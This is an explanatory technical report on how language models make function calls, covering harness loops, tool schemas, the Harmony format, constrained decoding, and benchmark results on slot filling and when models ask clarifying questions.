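# Function calling in language models: how tool calls are made, and how reliably earlier details are used

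## What is a function call, and which part of the system does what?

Function calling, or tool use, connects a language model to other software. A language model produces text, so it can describe how to book a flight but cannot reserve a seat by itself. With function calling, a developer gives the model descriptions of some functions, each a piece of code that does one job. The model can then respond with a function call, or tool call, which is a structured message that names a function and supplies the values it needs. A surrounding program reads the message, runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. Travel assistants, coding agents and customer-service bots work this way.

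Developers call the surrounding program the harness. It sends the conversation to the model, runs the model's calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own". The model also never receives a function's code, only its description and, later, its result, so it can't check the code when the description is vague. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a similar guide, therefore proposes an "intern test" of whether a person could use the function correctly given only the description.

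### A travel assistant with four functions

An invented travel assistant will serve as the example throughout. It has four functions:

| Function | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| log_in | username, password | an access token |
| find_flight | from, to, date | a list of flights, each with a flight_id |
| book_flight | token, flight_id, card_id | a booking number |
| cancel_booking | token, booking_id | a confirmation |

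An access token is a string that a service issues after login. Later calls must include it to prove that the caller has permission. Here both book_flight and cancel_booking need one, and cancel_booking also needs the booking number that book_flight returned.

The model learns of each function through a tool schema, a machine-readable description in a format called JSON, which stores data as named fields. This is the schema for book_flight, in the layout that OpenAI uses:

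```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "book_flight",
  "description": "Books one seat and charges a saved card. Returns a booking number.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "token": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Access token returned by log_in"
      },
      "flight_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Identifier of a flight returned by find_flight"
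      },
      "card_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Identifier of the saved card to charge"
      }
    },
    "required": ["token", "flight_id", "card_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The schema gives the function's name and purpose, then lists three places for values, with a type for each. The "required" line makes all three compulsory, and the last line rules out any others. A call that fits this schema looks like this:

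```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_3",
  "name": "book_flight",
  "arguments": {
    "token": "tk_9f27c1",
    "flight_id": "fl_204",
    "card_id": "card_2"
  }
}
```

All providers represent a function call as a function's name and some values, but their formats differ slightly. For example, OpenAI packs the arguments into a single string, while Google and Anthropic keep them as separate fields.

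An argument is a value that a call passes to a function, such as "card_2". A slot is the named place that the value fills, in this case card_id. The term "slot" comes from older research on dialogue systems, where a program had to collect a fixed set of details (a city, a date, a number of guests) before it could act. Slot filling means obtaining a value for each required slot. The value may come from the user, an earlier result or the answer to a question the model asks.

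### The loop

Suppose a user gives a username and password and asks for a flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 14 March, paid for with card_2. The work then goes through these stages:

1. The harness sends the model a request that contains the developer's instructions, the four schemas and the user's message.
2. The model writes a call to log_in, with the username and password as arguments, and stops.
3. The harness checks the call, runs log_in and receives an access token.
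4. The harness sends a new request. It contains everything from the first one, plus the call and its result.
5. The model writes either another call or an answer to the user. After another call, the process returns to stage 3.

Here the model next calls find_flight, reads the list of flights, and writes the call to book_flight shown above. When the booking number comes back, the model writes a sentence to the user and the loop ends.

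On Anthropic's platform, every response includes a field called stop_reason, which the harness checks to decide whether to continue. While the value is "tool_use", the harness runs the calls and sends back the results. Any other value ends the loop. The model may have finished its answer, but it may also have refused or reached the maximum output length, so the loop can end before the task is done.

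One output can contain several calls. For a return trip, the model could write two find_flight calls at once, one for each direction. Each call has an identifier, the call_id in the example, and the harness attaches the same identifier to the result to match it to its call. Calls are chained when a later one needs a value that an earlier one returned. For example, book_flight needs the token that log_in returns, so the model cannot write both calls in the same output.

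By default, the model chooses whether to call a function and which one to call. Developers can narrow that choice. For example, OpenAI's interface has settings that require at least one call, force a call to a particular function, or forbid calls.

The developer's harness usually runs the function. For some common tools, such as web search, Anthropic instead runs both the function and the loop on its own servers, and the developer's program reads the result. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of traffic is calls to functions that developers define for their own applications and run themselves.

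Research on function calling repeatedly uses two units, the turn and the step. Google's *Thought signatures*, part of the documentation for its Gemini models, distinguishes a turn, which is one complete exchange between user and model, from a step, which is a smaller action within it. In this report, a turn is one user message and everything the model does in reply, and a step is one model output. The Lisbon booking takes one turn and four steps: three calls and the closing sentence.

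In Google's example, a user asks the model to check flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, book a taxi for two hours before departure. The first call returns the status "delayed" and a departure time of 12 PM. The model then calls book_taxi with the time "10 AM". Neither the user's message nor the flight result contains that time. The model worked it out by combining the two, so filling in an argument can take more than copying earlier text.

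### The model keeps nothing between requests

A language model does not remember earlier messages between requests. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless". A chat with an assistant feels continuous only because the harness sends the conversation history again with each request.

The text that the model receives for its next output is the context. It holds the instructions, the schemas, the earlier messages, and the earlier calls with their results. Google sets the growth out as simple addition:

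- request 2 = request 1 + first call + first result
- request 3 = request 2 + second call + second result

By the end of the Lisbon booking, the context therefore includes the user's password, the access token, every flight that find_flight returned and the booking number. If the user then writes "cancel that", the harness sends all of this again with the new message. Both values that cancel_booking requires are in that text, and the model has to find them.

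Some interfaces spare developers from resending the whole conversation with every request. With OpenAI's newer interface, a developer can send only the new message and a reference to the previous response, and OpenAI's servers, which store the conversation, supply the rest. The model still has no memory of earlier requests, so it has to process the whole history each time, and OpenAI still charges for all of it.

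The history includes the visible messages and the intermediate reasoning that many current models write before they call a function. Providers want developers to send that reasoning back too. Google sends it in encrypted form, as a "thought signature", and its Gemini 3 models return an error if the harness leaves out a signature from the current turn. OpenAI also asks developers to send back the reasoning items that accompany a call.

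Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in a single request. Tokens here are short pieces of text, unrelated to access tokens. The model's output and reasoning count towards the limit, as do the function schemas, which OpenAI inserts into the instructions at the start of the context. OpenAI suggests that developers offer fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn. For larger collections, it provides a search tool that lets the model find a function and load its schema when a task needs it.

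The harness therefore has a lot of influence over what a model can get right. If it shortens the history to save space and cuts out the result of log_in, the model no longer has the access token. The model can call log_in again or ask the user, but it may instead make up a string that looks like a token.

### Origins and present use

Two research projects from 2023 shaped much of the later work. In *API-Bank*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built 73 working functions and 314 dialogues to test models on them. (An API, or application programming interface, is a set of functions that one program offers to others.) They described calling a function as "a slot filling task" when the function's description is already known. In one dialogue, where a user wants a reminder, the model asks for a username and password, obtains a token from a function named GetUserToken, and includes it in a call to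 AddReminder, the same pattern as in the travel example. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, made about 60% of its calls correctly, and the older GPT-3 fewer than 1%. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 1,645 functions from three public libraries of machine-learning models and trained a small model to call them. With no documentation in its context, GPT-4 invented a function in 37% of cases for one library and 79% for another; the trained model did so in 7% and 5%. In that test, the model had to recall functions from its training. A harness that sends schemas with every request removes much of that difficulty.

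Commercial interfaces arrived in the same year. On 13 June 2023, OpenAI let developers describe functions to two of its models, which it had trained to detect when a call was needed and to write the arguments in JSON (OpenAI, *Function calling and other API updates*, 2023). Anthropic at first had developers describe functions in the prompt itself, a format that its *Legacy tool use* advises them to replace with a structured one. Each application still needed its own code to connect to each outside service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, addresses that problem. Anthropic moved it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. A service that supports MCP runs a server, which gives any compatible harness a list of its functions and their schemas. The model writes a call as before, and the harness forwards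 it to the server. The release notes for the July 2026 version include an example of such a message, which again contains a name, "search", and an argument, "otters" (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

MCP has spread quickly. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) counts more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software libraries in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August as in January. Both sources have a stake in the protocol's success, downloads don't measure calls, and the foundation doesn't give the number of calls behind its multiple. Even so, MCP use has almost certainly grown. These figures exclude calls to functions that applications define without MCP, so they understate how common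 function calling is.

### Three questions about a call

A call is well formed if the harness can read it and it fits the schema. A call to book_flight with a missing bracket or no card_id is malformed, and an ordinary program can detect the fault before anything runs. Providers can prevent many such faults with constrained decoding, which restricts what the model can write.

A model can call the wrong function. A harness can reject a name that is not on its list, but it is harder to detect a mistaken call to cancel_booking when the user only asked whether cancellation was possible, because the function exists and the call may be correctly formed. Patil and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a call to a function that does not exist, while Li and colleagues use it for any call whose function differs from the expected one, whether or not that function exists.

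A function call can meet the schema's requirements and still contain the wrong values. Suppose the user moves the trip from 14 to 15 March after the first search, but the model books fl_204, a flight on the 14th. The token is valid, the flight exists and all three arguments are strings, as the schema requires, so the booking succeeds, but for the wrong day. Li and colleagues found simpler cases in 2023, such as a placeholder in place of a real value, or a company's name where the function needed its stock code.

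In their breakdown of GPT-4's errors, 68% were failures to find the right function, 18% were calls that the test system could not read, and only 14% were wrong or missing values. Two years later, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the best models excelled at single-turn calls, but that memory and reasoning over many steps remained open problems. A schema can require that flight_id be a string, but it cannot check whether fl_204 is still the flight the user wants, which depends on the rest of the conversation.

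## How does a model produce a call that a program can run?

A developer supplies schemas and receives calls in JSON, but a model works on a single sequence of tokens, adding one token at a time. Software therefore turns the schemas and messages into text before the model runs, then turns part of the output back into a function name and arguments. Developers who use a hosted model never see the text the model reads and writes, but OpenAI published the format for gpt-oss, a pair of models from August 2025 that anyone can download and run. The format is called Harmony, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) prints a full example.

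### From schema to prompt

A chat template, a short program that comes with an open model, writes the conversation out as one text. For gpt-oss it puts the schemas near the start, in a syntax borrowed from the programming language TypeScript. The schema for book_flight would come out like this:

```
namespace functions {

// Books one seat and charges a saved card. Returns a booking number.
type book_flight = (_: {
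// Access token returned by log_in
token: string,
// Identifier of a flight returned by find_flight
flight_id: string,
// Identifier of the saved card to charge
card_id: string,
}) => any;

} // namespace functions
```

Each description becomes a comment. The list of required arguments disappears because in this syntax every argument is required unless a question mark follows its name. The word "any" near the end is the result's type, so only the description indicates that the call returns a booking number.

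For its hosted models, OpenAI likewise inserts functions "in a syntax the model has been trained on". Small departures from that syntax can matter. The notes to OpenAI's Harmony library warn that gpt-oss will not work correctly without the Harmony format (OpenAI, 2025). Yet *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user's post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that the template published there for gpt-oss-120b departs from OpenAI's specification, mostly around function calls.

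### Where a call begins and ends

The model needs a way to mark which parts of its output are calls. Harmony uses special tokens for this. They have their own entries in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so a user who types the same characters produces ordinary text instead of a special token.

Every message that the model writes belongs to a channel: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for function calls, or "final" for the answer to the user. To book the flight, the model would usually write some reasoning first and then the following:

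1. a marker that opens a message, and the role "assistant"
2. a marker that announces a channel, then "commentary" and the recipient, functions.book_flight
3. a marker that announces a data format, and the word "json"
4. a marker that opens the body, and the three arguments as JSON
5. a marker that ends the call and stops generation

A tool call and a finished answer end with different markers, which the server uses to decide whether to run a function or show the answer. The parser takes the function's name from the recipient and the arguments from the body.

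The harness then has to check the model's calls. In OpenAI's printed example, the schema defines `get_current_weather`, but the sample output calls `get_weather`, apparently by accident. A harness would have to reject this call even though its markers are in place and its JSON is valid. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) describes a harness with separate errors for an unknown function, an unknown argument, arguments that do not parse, and an output that contains both a call and a final answer. It retries malformed calls up to ten times.

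### What models learn in training

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on Harmony after the main round of training on general text. In this later stage, the models learned to reason through problems and to use a web browser, a Python interpreter and any function a developer describes. They also learned to work without tools when the prompt doesn't offer them.

Models still sometimes call functions they haven't been given. Mavrin looked at public logs of gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real projects. The model had called apply_patch, a function for editing files, 860 times, although the harness had never defined it. Unlike the invented functions that *Gorilla* counted in 2023, apply_patch exists in OpenAI's own coding software, and Mavrin argues that the model was repeating a habit from training. When Mavrin's harness supplied the function, the failure disappeared.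 The smaller gpt-oss-20b tried to call functions even when the prompt included none. In a test on 651 pieces of reasoning from earlier runs, 4.8% led to a call to container.exec, which runs shell commands.

Other model families also have habits in how they write calls. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 38 models in one harness for *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*. Grok 4.20 used so many different names for the arguments that select lines of a file that the researchers made the harness accept the variants. When the prompt set a target number of calls, Gemini and Grok often wrote empty calls until they reached it.

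Mavrin's harness used the Harmony format throughout and defined the functions that gpt-oss-20b seemed trained to call. The model then solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, close to OpenAI's published 60.7%. The larger gpt-oss-120b had scored 26% on the public leaderboard, against a published 62.4%. The experiment shows that a low score can come from the harness, but not how much the functions and the format each contributed, because Mavrin changed both together.

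### Constrained decoding

Training makes a well-formed call likely but doesn't guarantee one. In a note titled *OpenAI*, Willison recalled that OpenAI's earlier JSON modes usually worked but could return invalid JSON, while some tools for open models already enforced a schema by controlling which tokens the model could select. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer the same technique, called constrained decoding, as "strict" mode.

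At each position, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the server picks one accordingly. With constrained decoding, the server first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules about what text may come next. Before each pick it finds the set A of tokens that the grammar allows, gives all the others a probability of zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

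```
P'(t) = P(t) / S    if t is in A
P'(t) = 0           if t is not in A

S = the sum of P(u) over all tokens u in A
```

Suppose a model is filling in the flight_id field of book_flight and has just written the field's name and a colon. In this invented example, it assigns a probability of 0.92 to a quotation mark, 0.05 to a digit and 0.03 to "null". The schema requires a string, so only the quotation mark is in A, the set of allowed tokens, and its probability becomes 0.92 / 0.92 = 1.

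The identifier comes next. Suppose the user has moved the trip to 15 March and a second search has found fl_311 for that day. Suppose also that the developer has tightened the schema, so that flight_id must be one of the two flights found so far. The model has written "fl_" and the probabilities for the next token are these:

| Next token | What it would mean | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204 | the flight on the 14th, now wrong | 0.50 | 0.625 |
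| 311 | the flight on the 15th, correct | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| 240 | no such flight | 0.15 | 0 |
| 402 | no such flight | 0.05 | 0 |

The probabilities of the two allowed tokens add up to 0.80, so the probability of 204 rises to 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. The grammar has removed the flights that don't exist, but the wrong flight is still more likely than the right one by five to three, because dividing both probabilities by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. Under the original schema, which accepts any string, all four tokens would have kept their probabilities.

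### What strict mode guarantees

Without constrained decoding, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, even careful prompting can leave a developer with invalid JSON, missing required fields and inconsistent types. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking function that needs a whole number of passengers. Claude might otherwise send "two", or "2" in quotation marks; in strict mode it sends the number 2. Anthropic also guarantees that the function's name is one that the request offered. The two providers differ in the details:

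| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | The newer interface tries to make schemas strict by default; the older one needs a setting | The developer sets it for each function |
| Optional arguments | The schema must list them as required, but can allow "null" as a value | The schema can leave them off the required list |
| Exceptions | Fine-tuned models that write several calls in one output | Anthropic's ready-made functions for operating a computer or browser |

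Both support only part of the JSON Schema language, so a developer may have to simplify a schema before strict mode will accept it. *OpenAI Tool Call Schema*, in the documentation of the open-source grammar engine XGrammar, notes that providers' built-in functions often come without the argument schema that the engine needs to constrain the arguments. A built-in function's public name can also differ from the name the model writes. For example, a Harmony-style model may write browser.search for what OpenAI's interface lists as web_search_preview.

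Strict mode uses a grammar to ensure that each token is a legal continuation, but the JSON will still be incomplete if the output reaches its maximum length halfway through an argument. AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use*, a guide to running Claude on Amazon's cloud, warns of this for a streaming option that sends arguments without checking them, and tells developers to write code that handles incomplete JSON.

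Required fields are more awkward, because the grammar can make the model supply a value that the user never gave. Suppose the user never chose a card, and the model has filled in token and flight_id. It assigns a probability of 0.90 to a closing brace, which would end the call without a card, and 0.10 to a comma, which would lead to card_id. Because the schema requires card_id, the grammar forbids the brace, and the comma's probability rises to 1. The model then has to write a string for card_id. An empty string fits the schema, and so does "card_1", even if the user has no such card. The model could have asked the user before it began the call, but the grammar gives it no way to ask once it is inside the arguments.

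It is unclear how often this produces an invented value, because neither provider's guide to strict mode gives a rate, but the schema's design clearly matters. In Anthropic's flight-search example, the user doesn't mention the number of passengers, and the model can omit that argument because the schema makes it optional. Under OpenAI's rules, the argument would have to appear, and "null" would be the correct value. If a developer makes it a required number and doesn't allow "null", the model can neither omit the argument nor set it to "null".

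### When the format breaks

When Gupta and colleagues first ran gpt-oss-120b on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, the model solved 42% of SWE-bench Verified, 20 percentage points below OpenAI's published figure. Some of its calls reached the harness with no arguments. Others had extra text in the function's name. For example, "shell" arrived with a channel marker and the word "commentary" attached, and the harness rejected the call because it had no function of that name.

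In one run, the model tried to read lines 340 to 380 of a file, but the function's name contained a stray marker and the harness returned an invalid-name error. The model could not see the marker, and its reasoning treated the error as its own mistake. After a second attempt also failed, it switched to a text search and did not read those lines.

Such an error also stays in the conversation. vLLM converts each output from tokens to JSON, the harness sends that JSON back with the next request, and vLLM converts it to tokens again. A marker that leaked into a name returns as ordinary text, so later requests contain a damaged record of what the model did. Gupta and colleagues found the problem because the damaged record no longer matched the server's stored copy of the conversation, so the server had to process the conversation again.

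They changed the server to report damaged output as an error, so that the harness could request a new output before the bad call entered the conversation. The score rose to 64.64%. They blame the server because a corrected version produced no parsing errors with the same model and settings. That explanation is reasonable but incomplete. By their own account, the model sometimes wrote markers in the wrong place at temperature 1.0, the setting OpenAI recommends for gpt-oss, which does not reduce the probability of unlikely tokens. Before the fix, the server passed these rare errors on as real calls.

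In smaller models the trouble often starts earlier. Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026), in *When Agents Fail to Act*, tested 14 models on 1,980 invoice-checking tasks, in which three cooperating agents had to read a document, query a database and update it. Among the Qwen2.5 models, success climbed steeply with size and then slipped:

| Qwen2.5 model (billions of parameters) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
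| 3 | 13.9% |
| 7 | 57.3% |
| 14 | 96.6% |
| 32 | 100% |
| 72 | 95.1% |

GPT-4.1 also completed every task, while GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its family, completed 85.7%. In the 990 tasks with images, the 3-billion-parameter model failed 881 times to make a valid call to the database update function. Huang and colleagues read 200 failures of this kind from three small models. In about 68%, the model wrote an ordinary sentence, such as one stating the payment amount, instead of calling a function. In the other 32%, it tried to call a function but got the name, the JSON or the arguments wrong.

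Strict mode addresses only that smaller group. It can correct database_query to db_query_tool, but it has no effect if the model never starts a call, unless the developer forces the model to make one.

These models are old now, and the open ones ran in compressed form through general-purpose software, so some failures may come from the kind of mismatch Mavrin found. The 72-billion-parameter model more often failed to start a call than the 32-billion-parameter one, so size alone doesn't explain the results.

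### Calls written as code

A model can also write its calls as a short program. The Lisbon booking might then look like this:

```python
token = log_in("ana", "her-password")
flights = find_flight("Lisbon", "Oslo", "2027-03-14")
book_flight(token, flights[0]["flight_id"], "card_2")
```

This takes one model output instead of the three the JSON version took, and the model doesn't have to copy the access token. But the script books the first flight on the list before the model has read the list.

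In August 2026, Patel, Sen and colleagues compared ordinary JSON calls with Python scripts in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, using 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic and 309 items from the BFCL benchmark. In the script condition, the models passed their script as an argument to a single function that ran it. An item counted as correct if every required call was present with the right values.

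Code did as well as JSON or better in 11 of the 14 models. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra improved most with code, each by 10.6 points, with Sol rising from 72.2% to 82.8%. Most of the other differences were small enough to be due to chance. Across all 14 models, JSON was slightly ahead, at 78.6% against 77.0%.

Three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, account for that. They lost between 20 and 27 points with code because they wrote a backslash and the letter n where their scripts needed a line break, and Python could not run the result. The prompt included an instruction to use real line breaks. Without those three models, code averages about 82% and JSON about 78%, but excluding them after seeing their results biases the comparison in favor of code. Writing calls as code replaces one set of formatting errors with another, which newer models mostly avoid.

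Code has a clearer advantage when a task needs many independent calls. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote complete sets of up to 70 JSON calls, but at 72 it began to leave some out, and at 100 it failed every time. When it wrote a script instead, it covered all 100. GPT-5.6-Sol managed 100 calls in JSON, so the limit doesn't apply to every model that uses JSON.

The functions in this test only returned their own arguments, so the results measure how accurately models write calls, but not the main advantage of the script above, which is that one line can use what another returned. Writing calls as code also reduces how much a schema can check. It can check three separate arguments of book_flight, but when the argument is a whole script or a shell command, it can check only that the argument is a string. OpenAI lets developers attach a grammar to such free-text input, which restores control over the syntax.

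### Whether strict formats cost accuracy

On the BFCL items, code did not beat JSON by the wide margin expected if JSON itself limited models. Patel and colleagues also cite Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in which restricting coding agents to code changed their pass rates by less than three percentage points, and *CodeAct* (2024), which found up to 20% higher success with code on tasks that needed several functions. On this evidence, the format matters for some kinds of task but makes little difference for many others.

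Constrained decoding could also introduce errors, because it rescales the probabilities of the next token without accounting for the tokens that would follow. Suppose a model is about to write the number of passengers as "2", in quotation marks. It assigns a probability of 0.70 to the opening quotation mark, 0.20 to the digit 2 and 0.10 to the digit 1. The schema requires a number, so the decoder rules out the quotation mark and rescales the rest, which raises the probability of the digit 1 to 0.33. Without the constraint, the model might have written a 2 after the quotation mark almost every time, and a line of code could have converted the string to a number. The effect shrinks as training moves probability onto the allowed tokens. If the quotation mark had started at 0.01, removing it would have barely changed the other probabilities.

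OpenAI describes a related problem with grammars that developers write themselves. A model using an unfamiliar grammar can produce long or repetitive output that is valid in form but wrong in meaning, and OpenAI advises developers to keep such grammars simple. For ordinary functions, it recommends always using strict mode. A direct test would run one model on the same tasks with strict mode on and off, but neither Patel and colleagues' paper nor the two providers' guides include this comparison.

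## What should a model do when a required value is missing?

A grammar can force a model to write a card_id that the user never gave, so the model has to notice the gap before it starts the call. Older dialogue systems did this with an explicit table of slots. A component called a dialogue state tracker updated the table after every user message. In an invented conversation, the table might change like this:

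| The user | from | to | date |
|---|---|---|---|
| wants to fly to Oslo | (empty) | Oslo | (empty) |
| adds the departure city and the date | Lisbon | Oslo | 14 March |
| corrects the date | Lisbon | Oslo | 15 March |

If a required slot was empty, the system asked a question that its developers had written for that slot.

Researchers scored these trackers by joint goal accuracy, the share of turns after which every slot is right. A tracker that misses the correction and keeps 14 March gets eight of the nine cells right, or 89%, but its joint goal accuracy is 67%, because only two of the three turns are entirely correct. The strict measure suits bookings, where one wrong cell is enough to result in the wrong ticket. It also penalizes invented values, because a slot that the user hasn't mentioned must stay empty.

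A language model usually has no such table. The schema lists what a function requires and the conversation contains what the user said, but nothing in the context shows which required values are still missing. To find them, the model has to check the text before each call, and it can write the call without checking.

In *HammerBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reintroduced part of the table. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. One learned to ask questions until it had every value it needed, then write the call. The other wrote a partial call after every user message, and an ordinary program compared it with the schema to find the empty slots. On 100 new conversations, the first version succeeded in 68% and the second in 84%. This was a small test of one small model, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gain this large.

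### The missing set and five ways to deal with it

The missing set M of a function is the set of its required slots R, minus the set K of slots that the conversation settles:

```
M = R \ K
```

After a login and a search in which the user picked fl_204, K for book_flight contains token and flight_id, so M contains only card_id. The hard part is deciding which values are settled. If a user with two saved cards writes "use my card", card_id is still missing because the message doesn't specify which one. If a user asks for a flight back, the departure city is settled even though the user didn't name it, because it is the destination of the outbound flight.

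A model has five options for a slot in the missing set:

| Option | When it is right | Travel example |
|---|---|---|
| Look it up | A function that only reads data can return the value | The user wants the 9 AM flight, and find_flight returns its flight_id |
| Infer it | The context leaves one reasonable value | After a trip from Lisbon to Oslo, the user asks for a flight back, so "from" is Oslo |
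| Use a default | The developer has set a value and a mistake is cheap | The instructions tell the model to search from Lisbon unless the user names another city |
| Ask | Only the user knows, and a wrong value would matter | The user has two saved cards and hasn't chosen one |
| Decline | No function, inference or answer can supply the value | The user has lost the number of a booking to cancel, and no function lists bookings |

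A model should usually try to look up a missing value first, because this takes none of the user's time. Users don't know internal identifiers such as a flight_id, so asking for one would be pointless.

### When a question is worth its cost

The choice between asking and guessing depends on three quantities: the probability p that the model's best guess is right, the cost L of acting on a wrong value, and the cost q of a question. A guess has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, so the model should ask when

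```
(1 − p) × L > q
```

These invented numbers measure cost in minutes of the user's time:

| Slot | p | L | Expected cost of guessing | q | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two cards to charge | 0.90 | 30 | 3.0 | 1 | Ask |
| The year, when the user writes "14 March" | 0.99 | 30 | 0.3 | 1 | Guess |
| The departure city for a search | 0.80 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | Guess |

The model is less sure of the departure city than of the card, but it should still guess the city, because the user can correct a search in seconds. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 95% sure" ignores how easily a mistake can be corrected. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to confidence thresholds in *Value of Information*. Their method weighs the expected gain from a question against the user's effort in answering it. In tests that included flight booking, it matched or beat the best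 hand-tuned thresholds.

The rule assumes that the answer will determine the missing value. If the model would be just as uncertain afterward, the question adds a turn without helping. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) notes that models without a signal for whether a question will help tend to ask safe, generic ones, and proposes that they ask only when an answer should both reduce uncertainty and improve the next call. The rule also assumes that the model can estimate p, which it can't do if it doesn't notice that a value is missing.

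### Invented values and needless questions

*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who wants to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The model picks Apple, looks up its code and adds it. The user then names Zeta Corp, and the model adds that too, so the list now includes Apple, which the user never asked for. Because the calls were valid, no error message would have alerted the model or the user.

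Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, measured how often models make this mistake and its opposite. They took requests that a function could answer and had a model rewrite some of them without one required value. For each request they prepared four responses: a direct answer, a function call, a question to the user, and a statement that the model couldn't help. They then checked which response each tested model considered most probable. Their published counts give these rates:

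| Model | Chose a call when a value was missing | Chose a question when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34% | 13% |
| xLAM 7B | 31% | 30% |

A call in the first column requires the model to invent a value, and a question in the second wastes the user's time. Llama almost never asked any questions, so it would have ranked first on a test that counted only needless questions and last on one that counted only calls with invented values. The larger Qwen model was hardly better than the smaller one.

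Declining was even harder. When no available function could handle a request, Qwen 2.5 72B chose to decline in 4% of cases. It chose to ask the user a question in 46%, although no answer would have helped, and to call a function in 37%.

Ross and colleagues gave the models a ready-made question to choose. In ordinary use, a model has to think of the question itself, which Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *ACEBench*, tested more directly. On requests that lacked a required value, a model passed only if it pointed out what was missing. Models that developers had specially trained for function calling did worse than general models of the same size:

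| General model | Passed | Model trained for function calling | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | Watt-Tool-8B | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26% | xLAM-7B-r | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13% | Hammer2.1-3B | 0% |

On ordinary requests, Watt-Tool scored 76% and Llama-3.1-8B 47%, so the special training may have taught Watt-Tool to make good calls but also to make them too often. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to a loss of generality. Formatting could explain part of it, because they also failed models that noticed a problem but didn't report it in the required form. Large general models did much better. GPT-4o passed 93% of a wider set that also included badly formatted values and requests outside the functions' scope.

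In *HammerBench*, the incomplete requests imitate real use of phone assistants. In the user logs behind it, 76% of requests had fewer than ten tokens, too few for most bookings. Wang and colleagues had each model write a call after the first message, when values were still missing, and again at the end, when the user had supplied them all. They counted calls that contained arguments they shouldn't have. All ten models did worse at the start:

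| Model | First message | End of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 52.5% | 18.1% |

An earlier version of the paper, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), reports 1,098 conversations. The error count includes misnamed arguments as well as invented ones, so the drop between the two columns is better evidence of invention than either column alone. For the two strongest models, the drop is small enough that it could be due to chance.

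Asking several questions at once is risky because users don't always answer all of them. When the user answered only one, ToolACE-8B's average progress through a conversation before its first error fell from 46% to 26%, while GPT-4o's fell from 73% to 69%. The weaker models tended to fill in the missing values themselves.

All three of these benchmarks mainly tested models from 2024, so the rates are history. The conflict between the two kinds of error remains.

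Asking for information the user has already given shows that the model has lost track of the conversation, whereas asking needlessly about an optional detail shows only that it is too cautious. When2Call counts both kinds of question together, since its complete requests already contain every required value. I have found no figures on how often models ask for information they already have in longer conversations, where users would find this most annoying.

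### Gaps that appear during the work

In the tests described so far, a careful reader could spot the gap in the request. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 programming and database tasks in which most gaps appear only once the model has started work. For example, a database task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a race without defining "quick". Each task had three to five gaps, and the model could ask about them by calling a function named ask_human. If its question matched a gap, it received the answer. Otherwise it received the words "irrelevant question".

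Trinh and colleagues scored the questions in two ways. Recall is the share of gaps that the model asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that matched a gap. They combined the two into one score, Ask-F1:

```
Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Ask-F1 gives a low score both to models that ask too many questions and to models that ask none. A model that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. A model that asks nothing scores zero.

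On the database tasks, the results were as follows. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

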